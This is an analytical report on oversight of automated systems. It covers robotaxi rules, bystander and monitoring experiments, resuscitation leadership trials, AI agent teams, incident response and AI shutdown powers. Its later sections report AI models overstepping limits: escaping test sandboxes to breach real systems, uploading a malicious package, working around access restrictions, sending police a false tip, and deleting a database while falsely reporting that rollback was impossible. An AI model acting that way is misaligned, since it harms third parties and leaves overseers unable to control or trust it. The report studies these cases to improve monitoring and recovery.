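A company can face a penalty of up to $10,000 if its car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The city or county has to sue to collect it. The 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco would qualify, but a car could block an ambulance for 25 minutes, far too long for a patient whose heart has stopped, without reaching the limit. The penalty is also small for a company that provides over 400,000 rides a week. The industry's trade association wanted legislators to see how the 30-second rule for answering calls worked first. That rule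 addresses the 53-minute hold, but a car can still block responders after the company answers.

Texas tightened its own rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked responders there. The new rules require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, and strengthen the state's oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

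The federal road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), wrote to the developers of driverless systems on 8 July that it had found a pattern of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares or smoke. It called this a "functional insufficiency" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). First responders in San Francisco and Austin had told regulators that the cars' performance was "backsliding" (Leong, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, 2026).

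NHTSA called for solutions by the end of the month but specified no penalties, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. The demand concerns what the cars can do on their own, while California's rules mostly concern the people who assist them remotely. A car that recognises a fire engine and gets out of its way doesn't need a remote assistant, so progress on the federal demand would also shorten the queue for assistance. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance.

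### Supervising ships from the shore

Shipping companies are developing ships that a person on land would supervise. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of such ships. They distinguish remote control, in which an operator steers the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator intervenes only when necessary. People would still monitor even a fully autonomous ship with nobody on board, usually from a control centre on shore.

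A supervisor can work as a backup operator, who keeps assessing the navigation data and decides whether to take over, or as a passive-control operator, who stays on standby until the system asks for help, much like a Waymo assistant. The backup operator is more likely to catch a fault that the ship's software has missed. The passive-control operator could cover more ships but would know less at the start of each emergency. The review found that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, so passive control probably saves staff at the point where mistakes are most likely.

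Taking over a ship also lasts much longer than answering a question about a traffic light. An operator who is steering one vessel through a busy channel can't leave it after a minute to help another. Suppose one person supervises six ships, and each needs direct control 2% of the time, at unrelated moments. Two or more would need it at once about 0.6% of the time, or roughly 50 hours a year.

But the moments are probably related. A storm or a failed satellite link could affect all six ships at once, as the blackout did with the cars. A control centre could keep relief operators on call and spread each person's ships across different waters, so that six ships caught in one storm would each have a different operator.

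## Whether naming a responsible person speeds up action

Giving each ship in a storm its own operator assumes that one person who knows the job is theirs will do better than several people who share it. The experimental evidence for this is strongest when people are unsure whether they should act. In hospital resuscitation teams, where everyone knows they must act, naming a leader has made little difference by itself.

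### Bystanders who share an emergency

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could. Students in New York sat in separate rooms and discussed their personal problems over an intercom. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. That speaker and all the others were recordings, so each student was the only real witness. The researchers varied how many other witnesses the student believed were listening and timed how long the student took to leave the room for help.

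| Witnesses, including the student | Students tested | Sought help before the victim's microphone cut out | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 s |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 s |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 s |

A victim with five witnesses has five chances of getting help, which may make up for each witness being less likely to act. If each of *n* witnesses has a probability *P* of helping by a given time, the chance that at least one does so is

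1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

This gives the victim an 86% chance of getting help by the time the microphone cut out with two witnesses and 84% with five, almost the same as the 85% with one. The number of witnesses mattered much more earlier on. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds after the seizure began, a lone witness would have helped about half the time, while none of five would have helped. An alert to five people could therefore be much worse than an alert to one when someone must act within 45 seconds, and about as good when there are several minutes to act.

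The students who stayed in their rooms seemed concerned. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided rather than having chosen not to help. Nobody who had waited three minutes went for help in the remaining three, which is a reason to escalate an unanswered alert to someone else instead of giving the first person longer. The students also said that the other witnesses had not affected what they did, so a company probably can't find out whether its staff have this problem by asking them.

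Later research has challenged the broader claim that crowds don't help. Darley and Latané began with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours had supposedly watched without intervening. Manning, Levine and Collins re-examined the case in 2007 and found no evidence for that story. A 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues confirmed that people help less when others are present, but found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies, which are easier to recognise. In 2020, Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and the victim was more likely to get help when more people were there.

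The camera footage and the intercom experiment can be reconciled. Philpot and colleagues counted whether anyone helped, which can become more likely with more bystanders even if each of them is a little less likely to help. People in a street can also see whether someone else has stepped in. The waterworks staff got the same alarm in different places and couldn't see each other's reactions, so their situation was much closer to the students'.

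Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues (1988), in *Who's in Charge Here?*, tested whether being named leader makes people more likely to act. They assigned participants to be leaders or subordinates in a group task, then staged a choking fit. The leaders were quite likely to help, even though this meant breaking the experiment's rules and giving up their position, while the subordinates generally didn't.

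This finding is encouraging for role prompts, because a title given for an unrelated task still seems to have made people feel responsible for the emergency. It also shows why a chain of command needs deputies, since the people left when the leader is out of the room tend to wait.

### Two people watching one system

People overseeing an automated system that rarely fails have little to do, and sharing the job gives each of them a reason to do even less. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant, where they had to do mental arithmetic, exchange coolant and check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Participants in one group worked alone, while those in the other believed that a partner at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would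 count.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner checked 85 each. Between them, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone (p = 0.18). The gap between individuals widened over the 48 minutes, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less. The study was too small to show that the second person added nothing, and it could not measure whether people missed faults because the automation never failed.

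In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person. Individual tracking and feedback also reduced social loafing in an earlier experiment with 46 people (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, 2013).

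Two people can share a monitoring task usefully if each expects someone to review their individual work. The waterworks could record which staff checked the chlorine reading and when, then discuss the record with each of them. A log that nobody reads would probably not have the same effect.

### The arithmetic of a second monitor

Suppose one person working alone misses 20% of faults. That is plausible for dull work, since people working alone in the 2016 experiment left 22% of their checks undone. Two equally careful people who make unrelated mistakes would both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults. But if sharing the job makes each person miss 45%, they would both miss 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, and the company would be paying a second salary without catching more faults.

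If a lone monitor misses a share *m* of faults, a pair does better only while each partner misses less than √*m*. For a monitor who misses 20% of faults when alone, that threshold is just under 45%. For one who misses 1%, it is 10%, so each partner would have to become ten times worse before the pair lost its advantage.

In Cymek's 2018 experiments, the number of faults found dropped by 25%. With that drop, a person who finds 80% of faults alone would find 60% when paired, and the pair together would miss 16% instead of 20%. A small experiment could easily fail to detect that improvement, so "no better than one person" probably overstates the loss a little.

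Larger crews can do worse than small ones. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who supposed that each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, crews of two or three would still do better than a single operator, but with more people the advantage would shrink and then reverse. The table shows a similar case, where each additional person lowers everyone's detection rate by 15 percentage points.

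| People watching | Each person misses | All of them miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 12% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 4 | 65% | 18% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% |

Nobody has measured whether the loss keeps growing at this rate, so the exact crew size at which the advantage reverses means little.

Two people can also miss the same fault without any loafing. If 10% of faults don't appear on the display, nobody watching it can find them. Two people who each miss 20% of all faults would then both miss about 11%, not the 4% expected if their misses were independent. A second person may catch more faults by watching a different instrument than by watching the same display very carefully.

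### Checking after a colleague or a robot

Many organisations have people check the same thing in turn, as when a second nurse confirms a drug dose. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022 with people who checked the quality of chemical products. Those who checked second, and could see that the first person made almost no mistakes, checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who checked alone.

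In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), an experiment at the Technical University of Berlin, 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while the others received boards on which an industrial robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images but missed five in the last 80. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

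The students with the robot searched for as long and uncovered as much of each image as those without it. They also said they felt responsible for the task. The researchers suspect that the students looked at the missed defects without paying enough attention to notice them. If so, reminding them of their responsibility would have repeated what they already believed, much like the role reminders in cars.

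The evidence for a difference is modest. The researchers report p = 0.029, but their test statistic (Z = −1.83) gives a p-value of about 0.07 in the usual two-sided test. Social loafing is also only one possible explanation. After 240 images in which every defect was marked, the students had good reason to expect the same of the next ones, and they might have relaxed in the same way with a marking tool that nobody called a teammate.

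The robot was still worth using. It marked 91 of the 96 defects and the students added 3.3, so a pair would find about 94 if the students left the correct marks in place. People working alone found about 80% of the defects, or 77. Reduced attention made the pair miss roughly one extra defect, far fewer than the robot helped it find. The comparison would be different if the five defects the robot missed had been the dangerous ones.

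### Accountability for the result

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability using a simulated flying task with an imperfect automated aid. People held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. They overlooked fewer of the problems that the aid missed and followed its wrong advice less often.

In a separate study that year, Skitka and three colleagues tested whether a second crew member would reduce the same errors. Cymek and colleagues report that two-person crews made about as many as people working alone. Together with the feedback experiments, this suggests that a company would often gain more from making one monitor's work visible than from adding a second whose work nobody can tell apart from the first's.

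These experiments measured how carefully people checked, not how fast they acted. Someone who has to justify a decision may recheck the instruments before making it, but a driver with five seconds has no time to do that. Fear of blame can also make people hesitate, as it might grid operators who have to cut off customers.

### Leaders in simulated resuscitations

Trials of simulated cardiac arrests come closest to directly testing whether a leader speeds up an emergency response. They usually measure *hands-on time*, the time when someone is compressing the patient's chest.

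A Swiss trial published in 2010 tested the effect of teaching people to lead. At the University Hospital Basel, 237 medical students treated a simulated patient in teams of three. The researchers then randomly assigned them to instruction in either leadership and communication or the correct position of the arms and shoulders. When the students treated another simulated patient four months later, those taught leadership compressed the chest for a median of 120 of the first 180 seconds, compared with 87 for the others, and started after 44 seconds instead of 67.

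Those are large gains for brief instruction, especially after four months. But only 23% of the leadership group had correct arm and shoulder positions, compared with 59% of the group that had practised them. The comparison shows that leadership instruction improved speed more than technical instruction did, but not how either compares with no instruction.

The *Cardiac Arrest Nurse Leadership (CANLEAD) trial* (2021) gave part of the leader's work to a second person. In 20 simulations with 120 staff at two Australian emergency departments, some teams had the traditional roles and others had a designated nursing leader alongside the medical leader. Teams with the nursing leader applied the defibrillator after 23.5 seconds, compared with 59 seconds for teams with the traditional roles. They also corrected poor chest compressions faster (7.5 seconds compared with 14) and addressed treatable causes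 of the arrest sooner (107 seconds compared with 210). Hands-on time differed little, at 91.3% compared with 89.9%, probably because it was already high.

Simply naming a leader did much less in Hunziker, O'Connell and colleagues' *Effects of designated leadership and team-size on cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2018). This trial put 408 students in 90 teams, some with a designated leader and others in which a leader could emerge. Hands-on time averaged 103 seconds with a designated leader and 106 without one. After adjustment, the data were compatible with a difference of between 16 seconds less and 10 seconds more for teams with a designated leader, which rules out a gain as large as the 33 seconds in Basel. Teams without a designated leader gave the first electric shock sooner, but their compression technique was worse. Teams of six did no better than teams of three.

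*Hands-On Times, Adherence to Recommendations and Variance in Execution* (2020) reports a larger trial with 940 doctors in 286 teams. The trial mainly compared three resuscitation procedures, but in some teams a tutor also named a random member as leader just before the start. Naming a leader made no difference to hands-on time (p = 0.99) or to whether the team gave every shock when it was due (p = 0.28). The paper's discussion attributes more consistent performance to designated leaders, but its results show no such effect.

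However, this trial was a poor test of hesitation. The researchers started timing when someone first touched the patient, so they would have missed any effect of a named leader on how soon the team began. Every team also had a sheet showing the steps, and typical hands-on time was already between 88% and 90%, which left little for a leader to improve.

In *The impact of brief written leadership instructions on leadership behaviour*, Haude and Marsch chose a leader at random in each of 20 student teams and gave every member about a page of written instructions on how to lead and how to follow. These teams compressed the chest for 65% of the first five minutes, compared with 52% for 16 earlier teams that treated the same simulated patient without the instructions. The instructed leaders also made 26 leadership statements on average, compared with 11 in the earlier teams. But the researchers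 did not assign teams to the two groups at random, so the later students may have differed in other ways, such as having had better resuscitation classes.

Mormando, Capogna and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of CPR coach presence and position*, tested the CPR coach, a role with its own task and an hour of training. The coach gives feedback on chest compressions so that the leader can concentrate on the rest of the resuscitation. Among 42 teams of junior doctors in Padua, leaders performed equally well with and without a coach, and team performance did not differ significantly either.

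The coach may have had too little to add. Every team had a defibrillator that displayed the rate and depth of compressions, which already provided some of the feedback a coach would give. The coach also replaced one of the three ordinary members, leaving fewer people to do everything else. Mormando and colleagues cite a review of seven studies that found better compressions and shorter pauses with coaches, but the reviewers had low or very low confidence in that evidence.

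### Training, a separate task or a title

| What the teams received | Effect |
|---|---|
| Leadership instruction (2010) | Started 23 seconds sooner, 33 seconds more hands-on time |
| A nursing leader beside the medical leader (2021) | Defibrillator applied 35 seconds sooner |
| A randomly chosen leader and written advice for everyone (Haude and Marsch) | 13 percentage points more hands-on time, without random assignment |
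| A designated leader (2018) | No clear change in hands-on time, later first shock |
| A leader chosen at random just before the start (2020) | No change |
| A coach with an hour's training (2026) | No change |

The clearest pattern is that a title alone did not help. Being named leader just before an emergency doesn't teach a doctor what a leader should say. Leadership instruction did help in the 2010 trial, and Haude and Marsch's results also suggest that it helps. According to the paper on the 2020 trial, the leaders in that trial might have had no effect because they lacked training.

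The evidence on separate tasks is mixed. The nursing leader in Australia took work away from an overloaded colleague, whose self-rated workload fell. The coach in Padua took over a task that a display already partly covered. A new role seems most likely to save time if it covers something that would otherwise wait until the leader was free. This explanation fits the results, but it came after them, and two trials with different staff and patients can't confirm it.

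A title worked for Baumeister's group leaders but not for resuscitation teams, probably because the two emergencies delayed people at different stages. When someone starts choking during a psychology experiment, people have to decide whether it is their place to act, and having a title can settle that. A resuscitation team already knows that the patient is its job. It loses time working out who compresses the chest and who fetches the defibrillator, and a leader speeds that up only by giving clear instructions.

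A leader could even slow a team down if the others start waiting to be told what to do. This might explain why teams without a designated leader gave the first shock sooner in the 2018 trial, though the trial did not test this. At the waterworks, a shift operator might see the chlorine rising but wait for the engineer to join the call, because the engineer is now officially in charge. The rule that either of them may switch the pump to manual without asking guards against this.

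Researchers could separate the effect of naming a leader from the effect of leadership training by giving teams in one trial either, both or neither. The researchers would need to start timing when the alarm sounds and include cases in which it isn't obvious that there is an emergency. Otherwise the trial would again leave out the situation in which naming a leader is most likely to help.

### A safety lead among AI agents

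AI agents that work in teams can also leave a problem for someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had teams of nine agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All nine agents ran on the same language model. One managed the project and gave each of the others a part of the program to write. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept.

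Across five models, programs written by a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than programs written by teams. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the gap was about 59 points. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own parts of the program. They were less likely to test the finished version on real data or to try to fix missed cases when they found them.

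The researchers then changed how the teams worked. In one version, the project manager appointed one of the eight programmers as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to edit anyone's files. In another, the manager first wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. They also repeated the experiment with a program that recommends news articles and should avoid misinformation. The table gives the change in safety score, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team.

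| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles that are not misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26 | +2, not significant |
| Safety document | +15 | +5 |
| Safety lead and document | +32 | +9 |
| Group chat | +13, not significant | +4 |
| One agent does everything | +24 | +12 |

In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work or refer safety concerns to the manager. These failures are as informative as the safety lead's success, because the waterworks also made everyone responsible when it showed the same alarm to three people.

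The safety lead helped on average, but not consistently. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 79 percentage points with Mythos Preview but made almost no difference with an older model, Claude Opus 4.1. In the news task, it had no clear effect without the document. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the lead's benefit in the sepsis task came from testing more and from finding and fixing more problems. They did not control those behaviours directly, so this estimate is less certain than the benefit itself.

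The score also rewards caution regardless of its cost. A program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis, at $4,000 per patient. A safety lead that pushes a team toward treating more patients makes the program safer by this measure, but a hospital with a limited budget might not consider the program better.

Naming a leader isn't the best remedy for every team of agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each acted for a different user. When the agents shared a budget, a team leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results. When the agents placed a group food order, blocking each one from ordering until it had read its messages helped. Like an action prompt, this remedy controls the order of steps without putting anyone in charge.

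It is uncertain how far the sepsis result applies to people. The experiment measured the quality of finished software. It did not involve an emergency or measure how quickly the agents responded. The agents may also have held back for a different reason than the students in Darley and Latané's experiment, who worried about overreacting and making fools of themselves. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train models to follow instructions closely, so an agent that leaves another agent's file alone may be doing what it was trained to do.

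The remedy might still carry over to people, because the safety lead had more than a title: it had a task that nobody else was doing and permission to fix whatever it found. This meets Flemisch and colleagues' condition that authority should match responsibility. The Australian nursing leader also had separate work. A person in this position would need more preparation than an agent, though. An instruction is enough to give an agent permission to edit any file, but people can be unsure what they are allowed to do, as the staff in Hawaii were.

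## Stopping and recovering AI agents in software

An agent with permission to edit any file can also damage any file, often before a person notices. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. Someone rewrites the returns policy at 9:00 am, and the agent starts treating every late parcel as lost. It issues 30 refunds a minute, each to a different customer. Every refund looks normal by itself, so no alarm sounds. At 9:40 a customer emails to ask why the shop has refunded her for a kettle she received.

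By then the agent has issued 1,200 wrong refunds. If the clerk who reads the email needs 20 minutes to find someone who may switch the agent off, it will issue another 600. In general,

wrong actions = rate × (time to notice + time to stop).

The shop can try to shorten both times, but it can also limit the rate of refunds. If the agent could issue only 100 refunds an hour without a person's approval, the mistake would have stopped at 100 until somebody approved more. The drawback is that staff have to approve refunds by hand when legitimate requests exceed the limit on a busy day.

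### Five jobs in one incident

Large online services have a routine for failures like this. Google's version, described in its 2016 book on how it keeps its services running, is based on the firefighters' Incident Command System. The incident commander assigns the jobs and keeps any that nobody else has taken. One team works on the system, and only that team may change it. Someone else keeps colleagues and customers informed.

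| Job | Who does it at the shop | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | The clerk who reads the email | A phone number that reaches the engineer on duty |
| Stop the agent | The engineer on duty | Permission in advance, and a switch that works without the agent |
| Lead the response | The incident commander | Freedom from repair work |
| Restore the data | A payments engineer | A record of every refund the agent issued |
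| Inform those affected | A communications lead | A list of customers, and facts the commander has confirmed |

In a small company one person may hold several of these jobs, but the commander should avoid the repair work, because someone busy with the refund records won't notice that nobody has called the bank.

The rule against outside changes is there because well-meaning colleagues can make a failure worse, as Knight Capital's technicians did when they removed working code during trading. The rule also has to cover changes made by AI agents. If the shop's bookkeeping agent starts correcting the accounts while the payments engineer is reversing refunds, the two may undo each other's work. The commander should pause every agent that can change the records being repaired.

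Few companies seem to have rehearsed what they would do in an AI incident. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders by the analyst firm theCUBE Research. Nineteen had agents in live use, and none of those let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. Only four of the 25 had tested their response to an AI incident. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but these companies rely heavily on a person catching a bad action before the agent takes it.

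### How often people approve

That person usually uses an *approval prompt*. The software holds an action the agent proposes, such as deleting a folder, until the user approves or refuses it. Many tools also let the user approve all future actions of the same kind. In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish, for communications networks, between output that is only advice, output that needs approval, and output that takes effect automatically within an authorised scope. They would let a language model propose changes but have separate control systems check and carry them out.

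Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. This approval rate doesn't show how carefully they read the requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a careful reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests, almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who reads none of them. The share of harmful requests that people refuse is a better measure. A company could measure it by mixing in a few fake requests that a careful reader would reject, and making sure that approving one has no effect.

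People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in February that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop"). This may be a reasonable way to supervise code that a programmer can still discard, but it is a poor way to supervise deletions, which finish before anyone can interrupt.

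Anthropic built a classifier, a program that decides most requests without asking the user. In the company's tests, it let through 17% of a small set of real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Without a matching figure for people, it is hard to know whether the classifier does better or worse than a tired programmer reviewing the same actions.

### Amazon's objection to human review

In mid-2026 several outlets, including The Next Web, reported that Amazon had turned against human review. The reports go back to one phone interview with Eric Brandwine, a vice president and engineer at Amazon Security, published in The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*. His words were milder than the headlines. He said that people "are not terribly consistent" and that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard".

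*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes the interview, in which Brandwine compares reviewers to hospital staff worn down by false alarms. Brandwine says people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". This is an experienced engineer's judgement rather than a measurement, but it agrees with what Bainbridge wrote about monitoring and with Mitchell and colleagues' argument about repeated approvals.

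Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that customers can run far more of them if nobody has to approve each step. But Amazon itself introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after a December 2025 outage involving its programming agent Kiro. Amazon blamed the outage on an employee's overly broad permissions.

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, so the records show that it acted on behalf of a particular employee, who remains responsible for the result. Narrow permissions and automatic limits largely replace approvals. At the refund shop, the clerk could use such a record to find out whom to call, which could save much of the 20 minutes. The record would not help if the employee were asleep, and holding the employee accountable would not recover the money from the 1,800 refunds.

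### A malicious package on a public registry

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. But according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected.

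In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry from which Python programmers download software. The package stayed there for about an hour. Android Authority reports that fifteen systems downloaded and ran it, and that it exposed a security company's credentials. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a live database with several hundred rows.

Ending the test would have stopped the model but left the package on the registry. Removing the package would have prevented further downloads but would not have helped the 15 systems that had already run it. The security company still had to replace its credentials, and someone had to tell it to. The jobs in the table were therefore split among several organisations with no shared incident commander.

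Anthropic found these break-ins by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some records. Staff came across those records in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, which dated from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

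A person who spent one minute on each flagged record would need about 77 working years to review them all. Human staff can't do the initial detection at that scale, so they depend on one model to detect what another has done.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster safeguard. A classifier monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A Level 3 car has a similar safe fallback, but here the software stops before alerting a person, so nobody has to respond within seconds.

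Such a monitor covers only the tests a developer runs itself. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on tests it had run on Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately allowed. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

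### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers less severe cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

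Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page asking for information about an unsolved murder, it sent the Philadelphia police an invented account of seeing someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of prohibitions permits everything it omits, including whatever its writer forgot. Allowing the model only to read pages would have been safer for a test on strangers' websites.

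The model sent the tip at about 11:30 pm on 18 July. The notification email went to spam, and neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic published its report 11 days later, after notifying the agencies involved. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They also stressed that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", as quoted in the headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

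The tip went undetected for the first 72 of the 83 days before the report. Nobody had received an alert, so the delay didn't come from confusion over responsibility or a lack of permission to act, and a named incident commander would have had nothing to respond to until 28 September. A monitor that flagged every form submitted to a real website might have caught the tip the night it was sent, since the evidence was in Anthropic's logs from the start.

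A named person with a deadline for telling the people affected could have made a difference in the last 11 days, because the police could then have removed the tip without waiting for Anthropic to finish investigating its other cases. The spam filter helped to hide the mistake, but it also limited the harm, because no detective spent time on the tip.

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This decision included a condition for restarting, which is easy to leave out when people are in a hurry to stop something.

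### One person with authority to stop

One named person should be able to stop an agent without discussion because delay can be expensive. An agent issuing 30 refunds a minute would issue 300 during a ten-minute call about whether the problem is real, while a mistaken stop would slow service for ten minutes. Since waiting could do much more harm than a mistaken stop, the engineer on duty should stop the agent first and investigate afterwards. Engineers will do so more readily if the company has promised not to punish false alarms.

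The engineer may be unavailable when the agent needs to be stopped, so the shop could name a deputy and also let anyone on duty pause the agent, while only the engineer may restart it. The engineer should still be responsible for stopping it, because when everyone has permission, each person may leave it to someone else. The safety lead in *Aligning AI Teams* similarly had both a task of its own and permission to carry it out.

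The objection that stopping isn't always safe is harder to answer. The risk depends on what the agent is doing and how it is stopped. A refund agent can safely stop at any moment, but if an agent that blocks fraudulent payments stops, either fraud gets through or honest customers can't pay. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records leaves some in the old system and some in the new.

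| Way to stop | What it halts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent no new tasks | Future work | The faulty task may be the one still running |
| Let it read but not change anything | All changes | Half-finished jobs stay half finished |
| Cancel its passwords and access keys | Everything that uses them | Other programs that share the keys stop too |
| Switch off the underlying model | Every agent that runs on it | Healthy services fail along with the faulty one |

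For the refund agent, the second row is probably best, because the engineer can still use the agent to look up what it did. The company has to choose an option for each agent in advance and test it. Otherwise, the engineer may discover at 9:45 that the refund agent shares its keys with the checkout, and will reasonably hesitate.

### Undoing what the agent did

Stopping the agent leaves 1,800 refunds in place. The payments engineer could restore the database from a 9:00 backup, but the shop has taken 50 genuine orders a minute since then, so restoring it at 10:00 would erase 3,000 of them. It also wouldn't recover money that has reached customers' banks. So the engineer has to reverse the refunds one by one, along with the stock changes and emails each one triggered.

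This depends on a complete record of the agent's actions. In theCUBE Research's survey, 11 of the 25 leaders acknowledged that they could not fully reconstruct what agents had done across their systems, Faye reports. Giving each agent its own identity helps, because an engineer can then search for everything that agent did. If the agent worked under an employee's name, someone first has to separate the agent's refunds from the employee's.

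An agent's messages are an unreliable guide to what can be undone. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes without permission. Its messages stated that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Someone who had believed the messages might have started rebuilding the database by hand and overwritten data that was still recoverable.

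Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing a customer or revealing a password to an intruder. Recovery then means warning people and replacing whatever the agent exposed, and each day of delay adds to the harm. The communications lead should start work as soon as there is a list of those affected, even if the engineers can't yet explain the fault.

### A state power to order a shutdown

California may give its government the power to order AI shutdowns. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols, sometimes together. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, released on 18 November. AI companies would have to develop verified protocols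 for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

"In an emergency" is a broad trigger. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, describes a narrower one, a company's refusal to contain a system that has gone wrong. Officials would so have to ask the company first and wait for its answer. That suits a dispute over a danger that develops over days, but it would be far too slow for an agent that does its damage in an hour.

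The official summary gives the authority to "the state" without naming an official or a deputy. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which advised on the recommendations, would be a natural candidate. Whoever holds the authority would have little direct ability, in Flemisch and colleagues' sense, because only the company's engineers can switch the model off. An order would pass from an official to a company contact and then to an engineer, and it could stall if either of them can't be reached.

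A "verified" shutdown protocol could be one that an auditor has read or one that an auditor has watched the company carry out. Only a drill would reveal shared keys or an out-of-date phone number, but a full drill would interrupt service for every customer. Companies could instead shut down one region or one product at a time.

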